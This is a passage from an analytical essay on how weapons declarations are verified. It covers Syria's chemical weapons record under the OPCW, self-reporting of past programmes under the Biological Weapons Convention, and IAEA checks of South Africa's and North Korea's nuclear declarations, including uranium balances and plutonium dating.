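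The Executive Council gave Syria 90 days to declare where it had made and stored the weapons used in those attacks, declare everything it still had, and resolve the outstanding issues. Syria did none of this. In April 2021 the member states suspended some of Syria's rights in the organisation, including its vote. This was the first such sanction against a member, according to Newsday. Syria still did not make an honest declaration.

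### What inspectors have found since Assad fell

Rebels overthrew Assad in December 2024, and the new government promised to cooperate. The OPCW holds that Syria's obligations continue whoever governs it, so the new authorities became responsible for correcting the declaration that Assad's government had signed. In June 2025 the OPCW moved the Declaration Assessment Team's work to a new Office of Special Missions, which also investigates past attacks.

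The inspectors' list of places to visit included the 26 sites Assad's government had declared and more than 100 others that, according to the OPCW's information, might have played a part in the programme. In January 2026 a UN official said that at least two of the places visited so far might qualify as sites Syria should have declared (United Nations' *Action Urgently Needed to Clarify, Eliminate Syria’s Chemical Weapons*). By May, at least four might qualify.

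Much of the early evidence came from samples. In August 2025 inspectors took samples from decaying buried barrels, which contained a chemical warfare agent and one of its breakdown products. They returned in January 2026 and took four more samples, which contained a second agent.

They could also question people who had worked in the programme, now with the government's support. OPCW's *Progress in the Implementation of Decision C-SS-4/DEC.3* (2026) reports that interviews with former weapons experts supported its earlier conclusion that Assad's government had not declared the whole programme. The government also handed over documents, starting with 34 sealed boxes in January 2026. By October it had handed over more than 100,000 documents, according to Syria's foreign minister.

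The main discovery came in May 2026, when a team searching several undeclared sites near the northern coast and in central Syria found dozens of aerial bombs and rockets, chemicals, equipment and thousands of pages of records. According to the news site Arab 48 (2026), Syria's mission to the OPCW gave its own count of 54 bombs like those dropped on Al-Lataminah in 2017 and 25 surface-to-surface munitions like those fired at Ghouta in 2013. The mission also announced that 18 people linked to the programme, including senior officers, were in detention.

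In June Syria amended the declaration again, adding another production plant, two storage sites, empty munitions and a chemical used to make nerve agents (Arab News, *Syria destroys chemical weapons for first time since 2014*). The Executive Council restored Syria's rights in July. In August inspectors verified the destruction of 42 of the bombs, the first chemical munitions they had seen destroyed in Syria since 2014.

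Those bombs were apparently empty, since the destruction plan approved for the site covered the Convention's Category 3 weapons, which are unfilled munitions and equipment for using them. Assad's government still had to declare them. The finds do not show that it kept hundreds of tonnes of nerve agent, but the full extent of what it hid is still unknown. Asharq Al-Awsat (2026) reported from the annual conference of the parties that in early November inspectors identified more equipment that had probably served to make or use chemical weapons.

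Inspectors may never find some of the evidence. The foreign minister said Assad's officials had hidden or destroyed records, and that mines and damaged buildings made the sites harder to search. Inspectors left the country for several weeks in spring 2026 because of security threats, and Syria says Israeli strikes have at times completely stopped the destruction work. Material can also disappear under a cooperative government. Seventy-five undeclared cylinders went missing from a site near Aleppo that Syria had reported to the inspectors, and the Syrian army opened an investigation.

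Russia, Assad's former ally, disputes what the finds mean. In September 2026 its ambassador told the Security Council that the OPCW was politicising the investigation and that claims about the former government needed "clear, verifiable evidence" (The National's *Syria begins destroying chemical weapon materials in break with Assad era*, 2026). At an earlier meeting, Russia questioned how quickly the OPCW had assigned blame for the new finds (UN News' *Syria*).

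This objection has some merit, because the new rulers fought Assad for years, control the sites and the documents, and benefit from proving him guilty. An inspector should ask who has had access to a bomb before treating it as proof of what Assad's government hid. But the case that the declaration was incomplete does not depend on the new government's word. The OPCW was reporting gaps in it a decade before these rulers took power, based on samples taken while Assad's own officials controlled access, and 17 of the amendments came from his government. Russia's doubts carry more weight on the question of who ordered a particular weapon to be hidden or used.

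### How the omissions came to light

In Albania, Libya and Syria, the weapons were discovered only with the help of a government that had no reason to hide them. Albanian officials found a stockpile left by an earlier regime, and Libya and Syria corrected their declarations after revolutions. A government can admit to a predecessor's false declaration much more easily than to its own, and Syria's new government regained its voting rights by doing so.

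Only in Syria had inspectors publicly established that something was missing before the government changed. Within a few years, their samples and interviews showed that the declaration was false, which was a success for the method. It still took until 2026 to find the bombs, because inspectors can know that a declaration has gaps without knowing which of a hundred sites to search or having the power to enter over a government's resistance. The inspectors in Syria were also helped by chemical traces from nerve agents, which can last for years in soil and containers. Libya's sealed shells left nothing comparable where inspectors were working.

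### The stockpiles that governments declared

Supporters of the Convention can reply that these cases are a small part of its record. Eight countries declared stockpiles: Albania, India, Iraq, Libya, Russia, South Korea, Syria and the United States. Together they declared more than 72,000 tonnes of chemical agents, and inspectors verified the destruction of all of it. The United States finished last, in July 2023. Russia and the United States held most of the total, and the amounts that Albania forgot and Libya concealed were tiny by comparison.

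This argument is strong because no other agreement has eliminated so much of an entire class of weapons under international inspection, which would have been impossible without mostly accurate declarations. States gave inspectors lists of stores and plants, and the inspectors found what was listed and stayed until it was gone. The Convention has done well by the more permissive standard that Goldblat described, under which small violations are tolerable.

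The tonnage, however, counts only declared material that has been destroyed, so it can't show whether a state left anything out of its declaration. For example, in September 2017 the OPCW confirmed that Russia, the largest possessor, had destroyed its entire declared stockpile of about 40,000 tonnes. Six months later, someone used Novichok, a nerve agent that Soviet scientists had developed, to poison a former Russian spy in Salisbury, England.

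Britain blames Russia for that attack, for the death of a local woman, Dawn Sturgess, later in 2018, and for poisoning the opposition leader Alexei Navalny with Novichok in 2020. It repeated these accusations in October 2026 in the Foreign, Commonwealth and Development Office's *National Statement of the United Kingdom at the OPCW 113th Executive Council*. Russia denies them. If Britain is right, Russia either left part of its programme out of its declaration or made the agent afterwards. A laboratory could produce the small amounts needed for such attacks, so inspectors could have accounted for every declared tonne and still missed them.

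## The Biological Weapons Convention: declaring past programmes without inspection

The Biological Weapons Convention entered into force on 26 March 1975 and has no inspectors. Its parties may not develop, make, acquire or keep germs or toxins for hostile purposes, or the weapons to spread them. A new party has nine months to destroy any stocks it has or convert them to peaceful use, but the convention does not require it to declare those stocks or show that they are gone.

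Jean Pascal Zanders reports in *Trust & Verify* (2025), the bulletin of the British verification charity VERTIC, that the convention had 189 parties by May 2025, nearly as many as the Chemical Weapons Convention. The same issue notes that the convention has no equivalent of the IAEA or the OPCW, and that its parties have never agreed how to monitor compliance. It does have a small Implementation Support Unit in Geneva, which SIPRI says helps to run meetings and handles the exchange of reports.

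A government that suspects another of breaking the convention can ask for consultations or complain to the UN Security Council, where any of the five permanent members can veto an investigation. Russia made the first complaint to the Council in 2022, about American-supported laboratories in Ukraine. Only China joined it in voting for an investigation.

### What Form F asks

In 1986 the parties agreed to exchange yearly reports, called confidence-building measures. At their 1991 Review Conference they expanded the reports and added Form F, which covers past activities in "offensive and/or defensive biological research and development programmes", according to UNODA's *Confidence Building Measures*. The reports are due by 15 April each year.

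On Form F, a state declares whether it has had an offensive programme at any time since 1 January 1946, and whether it has had a defensive one. If it has had either, it gives the dates and summarises the work. For an offensive programme, it should say whether it produced, tested, stockpiled or destroyed germs, or turned them into weapons. For a defensive one, it should cover subjects such as vaccines, detection and protective equipment. The state does not have to say how much it made or provide supporting documents.

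Form F covers research as well as finished weapons, so a state that tried to build a germ weapon and gave up should still declare the attempt. The declaration in the nuclear ban treaty would not cover an abandoned attempt to build a nuclear weapon. But under Form F, each state decides for itself whether its work was offensive. A laboratory that sprays anthrax into a sealed chamber may be testing a gas mask or a bomb, and its government can report the work as defensive in either case.

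The Chemical Weapons Convention later used the same look-back date. Japan's wartime programme, one of the few that ever used germs in war, killed thousands of people in China, but it ended with Japan's defeat in 1945 and so falls before that date. Japan can therefore truthfully report no offensive programme since 1946.

Under the instructions, parties "shall" declare past programmes, but the instructions come from a Review Conference and are not part of the convention. Governments generally treat the reports as politically binding, so a state that sends none breaks a promise to the other parties without clearly breaking the treaty. Form F is therefore weaker than a signed attestation.

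Nobody checks the answers. Under rules agreed in 1987, the UN forwards each report to all the parties "in the form received", according to its records. For each form, a state can tick "nothing to declare" or "nothing new to declare" on a cover sheet, so an official can repeat an old answer every year without rechecking it. The journal article *BWC confidence building measures* describes the forms and the process as largely unchanged since they began, despite advances in biology.

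### Who has answered yes

Canada, France, Iraq, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States have all declared past offensive programmes. The four Western countries had stopped theirs before they joined the convention, so declaring them did not admit a breach. Much of the history was also already public. President Nixon, for example, had announced the end of the American programme in 1969. Iraq made its declaration while UN inspectors were investigating the country. Russia's declaration was different because the Soviet programme had continued long after the ban took effect.

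Many other states have never answered. Participation in the yearly reports has grown, but in recent years only about half the parties have sent one. The Acronym Institute, a disarmament research group, found that about half the reports for 1991 were incomplete, as were between 15% and 25% in other years. Those figures cover the reports as a whole, and a missing page on vaccine plants matters less than a missing answer about weapons. But a state might leave Form F blank because it had no programme, lacked the staff to fill in the form, or had something to hide, and the other parties have no procedure for finding out which.

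South Africa left a real programme out of its declarations. Its apartheid government started Project Coast, a secret chemical and biological warfare programme, in 1981, although the country had joined the convention in 1975. The programme lasted until 1995. The Truth and Reconciliation Commission examined it in public in the late 1990s, and witnesses described murder weapons such as cigarettes laced with anthrax. In 2002, a 300-page report used public documents to show that the biological work had been both offensive and defensive.

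South Africa did not declare Project Coast on Form F, according to *Biological Weapons Convention* (2014), a paper from the South African research institute ISS. One of the paper's authors had also co-written the 2002 report. The paper treats the omission as one case among several. It also calls it troubling that nobody had openly acknowledged the omission, and for that reason questions how the form builds confidence at all. The American and British governments had pressed South Africa about the programme in 1994, but privately and based on their own intelligence. By the end of the decade newspapers had reported on the programme, but the exchange of forms still had no means of correcting the record.

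### The Soviet programme and Russia's 1992 form

In April 1979 an outbreak of anthrax killed at least 66 people in the Soviet city of Sverdlovsk, now Yekaterinburg. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat, and some Western scientists found this plausible. One of them, the Harvard biologist Matthew Meselson, took a team to the city in 1992 to investigate. They found that on 2 April 1979 most of the victims had been in a narrow strip downwind of a military laboratory. Animals had died in villages further along the same line. Tissue that two local pathologists had secretly kept showed that the victims had breathed in the spores.

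By then two senior scientists had described the Soviet programme from the inside. Vladimir Pasechnik, who ran a laboratory in Leningrad, defected to Britain in 1989. Ken Alibek, the deputy head of Biopreparat, left for the United States in 1992. Biopreparat was supposedly a civilian drug and vaccine enterprise, but both men said it employed thousands of people to develop weapons from diseases such as plague. Alibek added that the Soviet Union could make anthrax by the tonne. Outsiders have never confirmed some of his more dramatic claims about engineered viruses.

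The Soviet Union had taken part in the yearly reports since 1987 without disclosing any of this. In 1992 Russia's new president, Boris Yeltsin, acknowledged that military work had caused the Sverdlovsk outbreak, and Russia filed a Form F declaring an offensive programme that ran from 1946 to March 1992. Russia was admitting 17 years of violations of a convention for which the Soviet Union had been one of three official custodians.

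American and British officials still judged the form seriously incomplete, with far too little about Biopreparat, the programme's production capacity, and what had happened to the weapons. Later evidence supported them. In 1995 Kazakhstan let American officials into a former Soviet plant at Stepnogorsk, where they found fermenters several storeys high that could each hold 20,000 litres. American scientists also found that some spores were still alive in a stock of anthrax that Soviet troops had buried on an island in the Aral Sea in 1988.

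As in Libya and Syria, much of the physical evidence came from a new government. Russia itself was less open. A British and American team had visited four Biopreparat sites in January 1991 and seen equipment that suited weapons work better than the civilian research their hosts described. In September 1992 the three governments agreed on further visits, first to non-military sites and then to military ones. The non-military visits took place in 1993 and 1994. Russia then demanded equal access to Western drug companies, the governments could not agree on rules for visiting the military sites, and the visits stopped.

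Foreign inspectors have never examined the main Russian military laboratories, including the one in Sverdlovsk. The United States says that Russia still has an offensive programme and that its yearly reports have never shown what became of the Soviet one. Russia denies having such a programme. In 2024 satellite images showed large new buildings at one of the closed military sites, near Sergiyev Posad. The images cannot settle whether the programme exists, because defending against dangerous viruses requires much the same buildings as making weapons from them.

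### Why inspectors would struggle anyway

The convention is hard to verify partly because it bans a purpose. A vaccine maker may lawfully grow anthrax, but the same culture becomes illegal if someone intends it for a weapon. Bas ter Haar, writing in a UNIDIR newsletter, called this the problem of verifying intentions. The equipment also has peaceful uses. Daley cites work by Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe that contrasts missile silos, which are large, fixed and easy to recognise, with a fermenter, which could be making beer, vaccine or a germ weapon. Such equipment is used throughout ordinary industry, where companies have trade secrets to protect. A participant in a debate hosted by the BioWeapons Prevention Project (2011) thought that monitoring all the biotechnology in even one country would be impossible.

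A programme can also shrink to almost nothing before inspectors arrive. Chemical weapons have to exist in bulk to matter on a battlefield, and plutonium takes years to make, but a bacterial culture that doubles every hour multiplies about a million times in 20 hours if it has enough food and space. A government could destroy all its stock except one frozen vial, disinfect the fermenters and start again later. Turning the germs into a reliable weapon would take longer, but people who had done it before would still know how. An inspector who found no stockpile would therefore learn little about whether the state had once had one or could soon make another.

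Biological programmes can still leave evidence. The Soviet one left enormous fermenters, buried spores, graves and thousands of former employees, but it was the largest ever and had a fatal accident. Project Coast made small amounts for assassinations, and most of the evidence about it came from documents and witnesses. If past programmes are visible because of their scale, Form F declarations are hardest to test for small programmes.

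### Is the form worth having?

In the same 2011 debate, Filippa Lentzos describes the main aim of the reports as making national biodefence programmes more transparent, so that other states do not mistake them for weapons work. Form F was never meant to detect false declarations. Yearly reporting helps with transparency because someone in each ministry has to ask what the laboratories are doing, and other governments get a text they can ask questions about.

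The form also leaves a dated record that later evidence can contradict. Russia declared the Soviet programme in 1992, which makes it much harder for its officials to deny that the programme existed, though they can still dispute American claims about the present. The lack of penalties may have helped Yeltsin's government to be candid, since admitting a huge violation did not automatically trigger sanctions or inspections.

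The risk that the form gives false assurance, which is the usual objection to it, seems fairly small in practice because the governments with the most at stake did not rely on it. Britain and the United States believed defectors over the Soviet reports, and did not take South Africa's silence as proof that it had no programme. Smaller states without their own intelligence services are more exposed, because a form declaring no past programme is very weak evidence but may be most of what they know.

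A more serious weakness is that a state faces no consequence for failing to file a declaration. A government that never files avoids the risk of being caught in a false statement. Zanders argues that the norm against germ weapons is strong because no state will admit to having an offensive programme. He is probably right, but the same norm gives a guilty government a strong reason to answer no or say nothing. Russia answered yes only after its programme had already been exposed. The Arms Control Association's *BWC 2006* concluded that the whole exchange had "done little to increase transparency".

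### Talks on verification

Negotiators tried to turn the political promise into a legal duty in the 1990s. A draft protocol by the BWC Ad Hoc Group provided that each party "shall declare" its past offensive and defensive programmes. Negotiators had not agreed on an exception, left in square brackets, for states that had already reported these programmes in the yearly exchange. The protocol would also have created an inspectorate. The talks collapsed in 2001, when the United States rejected the text. Daley attributes the failure to disputes over commercial secrets, biodefence and export controls, which the nature of the technology made harder to resolve.

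The parties put verification back on the agenda in 2022 by setting up a working group, which decides by consensus. The BWC Working Group's *Draft final report of the Working Group* (2025) proposed a review of the yearly forms every five years, more help for states that struggle to complete them, and a website for voluntary transparency projects. It said such projects are "not a substitute for verification". None of these proposals would have anyone check a Form F.

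Progress has been slow even on procedure. According to the BWC *Draft report of the 2025 Meeting of States Parties* (2025), the parties could not agree on a programme of work or rules of procedure at their December 2025 meeting. They closed the meeting on the first of its three scheduled days.

The working group made more progress in August 2026. Richard Guthrie, an independent observer, reported on the session day by day in CBW Events' *The Ninth Session of the BWC Working Group* (2026). Most delegations supported the draft, though Iran and Russia had raised objections at recent sessions. The draft would create another open-ended working group to discuss verification. The United States questioned references to "legally-binding" measures, and delegates argued over what the new group could discuss. A compromise, recorded in a United Nations transcript, would let it discuss prohibited activities,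 agents and their quantities, and equipment and means of delivery.

By the last day of the penultimate session, delegates had provisionally agreed the whole section on confidence-building and nearly all the disputed topics for the verification group, according to CBW Events' *The final day of the penultimate session and some reflections* (2026). About 93.5% of the full text had at least informal agreement. But any state can still withdraw its consent to a paragraph if the report as a whole fails.

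The group's final session was due to run from 7 to 11 December 2026. According to NTI's *Biological Risks Are Growing. The BWC is Working to Keep Up* (2026), that left five negotiating days before the 2027 Review Conference. The Italian ambassador Leonardo Bencini, who had presided over the 2022 conference, told delegates in August that he was optimistic, but that without an agreement "the whole process risks imploding". An agreement would create a new forum for discussing verification but would not provide any inspectors.

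## South Africa and North Korea: declarations checked against nuclear material

A nuclear bomb needs plutonium or highly enriched uranium, and both are much harder to get rid of than a bacterial culture. A government that scraps a bomb still has the metal from its core, the plant that made the metal, and the waste from production. In the early 1990s, inspectors used this evidence to test two declarations, and found South Africa's believable and North Korea's false.

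### The initial report

A state that accepts comprehensive safeguards must send the IAEA an initial report. Kelley (2023), in *Verifying Nuclear Disarmament*, describes this as the state's official list of all its nuclear material subject to safeguards. The report is due within 30 days of the end of the month in which the agreement takes effect. The state does not have to explain where the material came from or what it was for.

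On paper, then, the initial report is a declaration about the present. But a state's stock is whatever remains of everything it ever made or imported, so inspectors can test completeness only by working through the past. They calculate what the state ought to have:

expected stock = made + imported − exported − used up − lost as waste

They then compare the result with the declared stock. A shortfall might mean that the state has hidden material, or only that old measurements were inaccurate.

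Inspectors can draw up a balance of an enrichment plant's uranium-235, the isotope that sustains a chain reaction. Natural uranium is about 0.7% uranium-235. The plant splits this feed into a small enriched stream and a large depleted one. It neither creates nor destroys uranium-235, so the amount going in must equal the amount coming out.

Suppose a plant takes in 1,000 kg of natural uranium, containing 7.1 kg of uranium-235, and its owner declares 5 kg of product enriched to 90%. The product accounts for 4.5 kg of the uranium-235. The other 2.6 kg should be in the 995 kg of depleted uranium, at a concentration of 0.26%. If the depleted uranium contains only 0.21%, about half a kilogram of uranium-235 is missing, and the plant could have made about half a kilogram of undeclared bomb material.

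The measurement error of only 0.05 percentage points here amounts to more than a tenth of the declared output. At a plant that had made 500 kg of product, the same error would amount to about 50 kg of uranium-235. The IAEA treats 25 kg as roughly enough for one bomb.

### South Africa's report of 1991

South Africa began secret work on nuclear explosives in 1971, at first for possible use in mining, and made it a weapons programme in 1974. The state's Atomic Energy Corporation (AEC) enriched the uranium at a pilot plant at Pelindaba, near Pretoria. When the government halted production in November 1989, it had six finished devices and the core of a seventh. In February 1990 President F. W. de Klerk ordered them dismantled. Workers melted down the cores, and the last of the uranium went back to the AEC on 6 September 1991. South Africa had joined the NPT in July, and its safeguards agreement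 took effect ten days after the last delivery.

The initial report followed on 30 October and included a large stock of highly enriched uranium. The Belfer Center's *Verifying the Dismantlement of South Africa's Nuclear Weapons Program* notes that the report did not mention weapons, and Kelley confirms that this omission broke no rule.

The IAEA's *South Africa's Nuclear Capabilities* (1992) contains the first findings on whether this inventory was complete. The AEC offered the operating records of the closed pilot plant. The inspectors considered these insufficient, and the AEC agreed to add the accounts, electricity data, import history and the records of a second, larger enrichment plant.

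Safeguards agreements require a state to keep records for only five years, but many of South Africa's went back to the mid-1970s. There were too many to read in full, so the team sampled them at random and closely studied the periods when output had risen or fallen. It compared the declared output with the feed, the number of enrichment stages running and the power consumed, and found the records agreed with one another.

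An enrichment plant uses a great deal of electricity, so a secret production run should have appeared as consumption that the declared output did not explain. But the electricity data began only in 1980, so this check did not cover the plant's first 19 months of highly enriched uranium production, which supplied the first bomb.

The team's uranium-235 balances did not close for either plant, probably because the AEC had no formal system for checking its measurements of depleted uranium. It had measured its enriched uranium carefully, but considered depleted uranium almost worthless. Managers had also been unwilling to stop production to measure what was inside the pipes. The IAEA reported the discrepancies and concluded that it had "found no evidence" that the inventory was incomplete.

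Inspectors also checked whether the records were genuine. In *The Path towards Strengthened Safeguards*, an oral history from the American national laboratory PNNL, former IAEA officials recall taking samples of the paper and ink to outside agencies, including the FBI. The agencies confirmed the dates. The inspector who rebuilt the plant's 15-year history with a hand calculator had never doubted the records, because he had come to recognise individual operators' habits and did not think anyone could fake them.

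### What the 1992 inspection missed

The team learned much less about what the material had been for than about the material itself. It visited Vastrap, an air force range in the Kalahari Desert, where it saw a corrugated metal building about twenty metres wide that officials described as a store and workshop. The team took samples and reported no evidence of a nuclear test there.

That was correct, since South Africa had not tested one at Vastrap. But the following year it disclosed that it had dug two shafts there in the 1970s for underground nuclear tests. Officials had also mentioned an abandoned plan for a research reactor on the Cape coast. They later acknowledged that the reactor might have produced plutonium and tritium for weapons.

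The inspectors may have suspected more than they published. The officials in the oral history recall that South Africa had far too much highly enriched uranium for its one research reactor. The team's leader was relieved when the government admitted to the weapons, because otherwise, he said, "we would have to say it".

### Checking the weapons story

De Klerk announced the programme to parliament on 24 March 1993. A week earlier he had ordered officials to destroy its technical documents, and they finished the day before his speech. He then invited the IAEA to examine what was left.

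According to the IAEA's *The Denuclearization of Africa* (1993), the team then worked with nuclear weapons experts to question the people who had run the programme at the AEC and at Armscor, the state arms company that had built most of the bombs. It used the interviews and surviving official papers to compile a history of the programme that it could test against other evidence.

The most important test was an audit of the highly enriched uranium. The AEC had recorded what it sent to Armscor, and Armscor had recorded what it took out of each bomb and sent back. The records matched. The inspectors concluded that all the highly enriched uranium had returned and was under safeguards when the agreement took effect.

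They had less evidence for natural and depleted uranium, because neither organisation had recorded how much it used in experimental devices. Both regarded it as ordinary metal. This gap is less serious because nobody can make a bomb from natural uranium without enriching it first.

For the other bomb parts, Armscor had brief handwritten lists of what it had dismantled, and logbooks recording how it had built each device. The inspectors compared the identification numbers on some surviving damaged components with the logbooks and the lists, and found them consistent. No dismantling records existed for the experimental devices or for the first device, which South Africa had built to demonstrate its capability in an underground test.

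Team members visited the workshops, the vaults where the bombs had been stored, and several military sites. South Africa let them into every place they asked to see, including some it had not listed. At one firing range on the Cape, where armour-piercing weapons had been tested, they found no link to the nuclear programme. In July inspectors watched workers fill the Kalahari shafts with sand and reinforced concrete.

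The team also greatly reduced the discrepancy in the pilot plant's uranium-235 balance after four more visits and another look at the records of particular operating periods and shutdowns. Technical reports helped by describing chemical losses peculiar to that plant. Inspectors also measured some of the uranium in thousands of waste drums.

### What the IAEA concluded

The 1993 report states that "it is reasonable to conclude" that the amount of highly enriched uranium the plant could have produced is consistent with the amount declared. It also states that the team "found no indication" that any sensitive weapon components remained usable. Both findings are carefully worded, and neither confirms that South Africa had declared everything.

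The report does not give the remaining discrepancy in kilograms, so an outside reader cannot calculate how much uranium might be hidden in it. The balance for the larger plant was still unresolved. South Africa had also refused to identify its foreign suppliers and had withheld the shipping documents in 1992, so the IAEA had to rely more on South Africa's word about imports. Kelley explains that because the country had been under sanctions, disclosure could have led to the prosecution of people and companies still there.

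Even so, the evidence for the main conclusion was good. To hide a bomb's worth of uranium, officials would have had to forge years of operating logs, get the paper and ink right, and keep the forgeries consistent with the feed, waste and electricity use. The evidence about the weapons was weaker. Kelley, the team's weapons engineer, writes that South Africa's declarations about them proved true "as far as could be determined". He considers verifying uranium production well within the IAEA's abilities, but verifying the construction and destruction of the bombs beyond them. However, the total amount of uranium limits how many bombs South Africa could have made, so checking the uranium also partly checks the declarations about weapons.

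The remaining questions took years to settle. According to Kelley, the IAEA had verified by 1995 that the initial report was correct, but it reached its strongest finding, the broader conclusion, only in 2010, and in 2012 it was still working out what some of the waste contained.

Kelley's first lesson from South Africa, Iraq and Libya is that nobody should destroy evidence before inspectors have analysed it. But there is also a good argument for destroying bomb drawings, because a drawing that proves how a bomb was built can help somebody build another. The IAEA recommended destroying the remaining design records after three months, and inspectors helped burn truckloads of paper in the desert. The agency lost its own working files in the late 1990s and, according to Kelley, shredded some of them when they turned up in 2008. The 1993 conclusions still stand, and because of them South Africa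 did not need a second check under the nuclear ban treaty, but nobody could now repeat the work behind them.

### North Korea's single campaign

North Korea joined the NPT in December 1985 and should have had a safeguards agreement within 18 months. It brought one into force in April 1992, nearly five years late, and sent its initial report on 4 May. According to Fischer (1997), *The DPRK's Violation of its NPT Safeguards Agreement with the IAEA*, the report listed a small reactor North Korea had built itself, two much larger ones under construction, and a "radiochemical laboratory". The laboratory was really a reprocessing plant, which dissolves used reactor fuel and chemically separates out the plutonium.

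North Korea showed inspectors less than 100 grams of plutonium. It said the material came from damaged fuel rods and that it had separated plutonium only once, in 1990. Inspectors sampled the plutonium and the liquid waste that supposedly came from the same separation. By July 1992, the results did not match North Korea's account.

According to the *Report by the Director General of the International Atomic Energy Agency* (1993), the plutonium matched neither the declared history of the fuel nor the waste. The mismatch with the waste is particularly hard to explain away. The mixture of plutonium isotopes in a fuel rod depends on how long the rod stayed in the reactor. Reprocessing separates chemical elements but leaves the plutonium isotopes in the same proportions, so traces of plutonium in the waste should have the same mixture as the product. A different mixture suggests that the waste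 and the product came from different fuel.

### Dating plutonium

Plutonium also contains a clock. One isotope, plutonium-241, decays into americium-241 with a half-life of about 14.3 years. Americium is a different element, so reprocessing removes it from the plutonium. Immediately after a clean separation there is none, and from then on it accumulates at a known rate. If *t* is the number of years since separation, then:

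americium-241 ÷ remaining plutonium-241 = 2^(*t*/14.3) − 1

This ignores the decay of the americium itself, which has a half-life of more than 400 years and makes little difference over so short a time. For every 1,000 atoms of plutonium-241 present at separation, the figures are:

| Years since separation | Plutonium-241 left | Americium-241 formed | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 953 | 47 | 0.05 |
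| 2 | 908 | 92 | 0.10 |
| 3 | 865 | 135 | 0.16 |

Suppose a government says that it separated its plutonium in July 1990, and an inspector takes a sample in July 1992. The ratio should be about 0.10. If the laboratory finds 0.16, the government separated the plutonium about three years before the sample, in 1989, and the stated date is wrong. The inspector does not need to know how much plutonium the state made, because the ratio does not depend on the amount. At this age, an error of 0.005 in the ratio changes the date by only about a month.

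The method has weaknesses. If the separation left some americium in the plutonium, the plutonium will look older than it is. Mixing batches can also mislead, since equal amounts of one-year-old and three-year-old plutonium would give a ratio of about 0.10 and look two years old. A government could purify old plutonium again to make it look newer, but it would also have to deal with the residues in the pipes, work areas and waste tanks. If samples from different parts of a plant give different ages, the operator will struggle to claim that there was only one campaign.

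The main text of the 1993 report does not name the isotopes the IAEA measured. Later accounts generally list americium dating among the methods that exposed the false claim. Fischer writes that the analyses showed several campaigns, and therefore more plutonium than North Korea had declared.

They did not show how much more, because a date can prove that another campaign took place but not whether it yielded a few grams or enough for a bomb. The IAEA told North Korea in January 1993 that it could not rule out additional plutonium, "grams or kilograms".

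### The special inspection

To estimate the amount, inspectors needed the rest of the waste. The United States had given the IAEA satellite images of two structures at the Yongbyon nuclear centre that looked like waste stores. Neither was in the initial report. North Korea had planted trees around them, which Fischer regards as camouflage. Inspectors had briefly visited one of them in September 1992 and seen what appeared to be a one-storey building under military control. Later information indicated that it had a basement, which they had not entered.

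North Korea refused to let the inspectors return, arguing that the sites were military and unrelated to its nuclear work, and that the IAEA should not use information from a third party. Governments have a real interest in keeping inspectors from acting on a rival's accusations, but the IAEA replied convincingly that its own samples had already cast doubt on the report, so it could not ignore evidence about where the explanation might be. It added that military sites were not exempt from inspection.

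On 9 February 1993 the IAEA's director general, Hans Blix, formally asked for a special inspection, which lets the agency seek access beyond its routine visits when a state's information is inadequate. North Korea refused again and, on 12 March, announced that it would leave the NPT. On 1 April the IAEA's board found North Korea in breach of its safeguards agreement and reported it to the UN Security Council, which in May only invited the country to comply. In June the United States persuaded North Korea to suspend its withdrawal, one day before it was due to take effect.

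The IAEA lost another source of evidence the following year, when North Korea unloaded the fuel from its small reactor. That fuel could have helped to show whether the core was the original one, because rods that had been there from the start would have absorbed more neutrons than replacements. If North Korea had removed only some damaged rods, as it claimed, most of the core should have been original. The IAEA asked to select and measure rods as they came out. The Los Angeles Times' *U.N. May Lose Track of Korea Plutonium* (1994) reported Blix's warning in late May that his inspectors might soon lose the chance to establish whether North Korea had diverted plutonium. North Korea rejected the IAEA's request and unloaded the fuel so haphazardly that reconstructing its history became virtually impossible.

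In October 1994 the United States and North Korea signed the Agreed Framework, under which North Korea froze its plutonium programme in return for fuel oil and two modern reactors. North Korea did not have to let the IAEA check its initial report fully until much of the reactor project was complete, at least five years later. In Fischer's view, Washington decided it could accept not knowing how much plutonium North Korea had already separated, as long as it separated no more. That was a defensible choice when war seemed possible. The agreement collapsed in 2002 before the special inspection took place, and North Korea tested its first nuclear bomb in 2006.

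### Nuclear archaeology

North Korea's reactor may still hold evidence of its past production that the government could not remove with the fuel. In 1993 the American physicist Steve Fetter proposed what he called nuclear archaeology, working out a plant's past production from physical traces in its permanent parts or its waste. The best-known version applies to reactors with graphite-block cores, like North Korea's.

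The graphite contains trace impurities such as boron. Neutrons destroy one isotope of boron much faster than the other, so the ratio between them shifts as the reactor runs. Because neutrons also turn uranium into plutonium, an inspector who measures such ratios in enough parts of the core can estimate the total plutonium made over the reactor's life. The estimate also requires a good computer model of the reactor.

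Researchers usually put the error at around 5% under good conditions. If a small reactor has made 40 kg of plutonium, 5% is 2 kg, well below the 8 kg that the IAEA treats as enough for a bomb. If a large programme has made 100 tonnes, 5% is 5 tonnes, enough for more than 600 bombs. The method would be a strong test of a small country's declaration, but a fairly weak test of an American or Russian one unless good records narrowed the range.

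Graphite sampling also measures only the total plutonium a reactor has made, without showing when it was made or where it is now. North Korea restarted its reactor in 2003, so an inspector who sampled the graphite today would have to subtract the plutonium made since then to test the country's 1992 declaration. Enrichment plants are even harder to check because their nearest equivalents to a graphite core are the depleted uranium and the deposits in the pipes. A state may have kept poor records of the depleted uranium and thrown away the deposits.

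### What made checking possible

Inspectors detected North Korea's false statement from a few small samples and without much help from its government, because the evidence was in material the government had handed over. The government may not have known how much a laboratory could learn from that material. A better-informed state would probably have prepared its samples and its story more carefully. To determine how much nuclear material North Korea had failed to declare, inspectors needed access that no laboratory method could replace.

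Romania's case shows how much a government's cooperation helps inspectors. In 1992 its new government disclosed that the old regime had secretly separated plutonium in December 1985. An IAEA special inspection confirmed this and put the amount at about 100 milligrams, as Blix stated in a report circulated by the United Nations. Without similar cooperation from North Korea, the IAEA could not determine whether North Korea had separated grams or kilograms of plutonium.

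In South Africa, Kelley writes, environmental sampling played almost no role, and the one surprise, some highly enriched uranium at a firing site, turned out to be contamination from a workshop. Inspectors relied mostly on old records, which had survived partly by luck. If the AEC had thrown out its logs after five years, as the rules allowed, the inspectors would have had no good way to tell whether any uranium was missing. Von Baeckmann, Dillon and Perricos, three of the IAEA officials involved, point out that inspectors also depended on the South African authorities for access to closed plants and archives.

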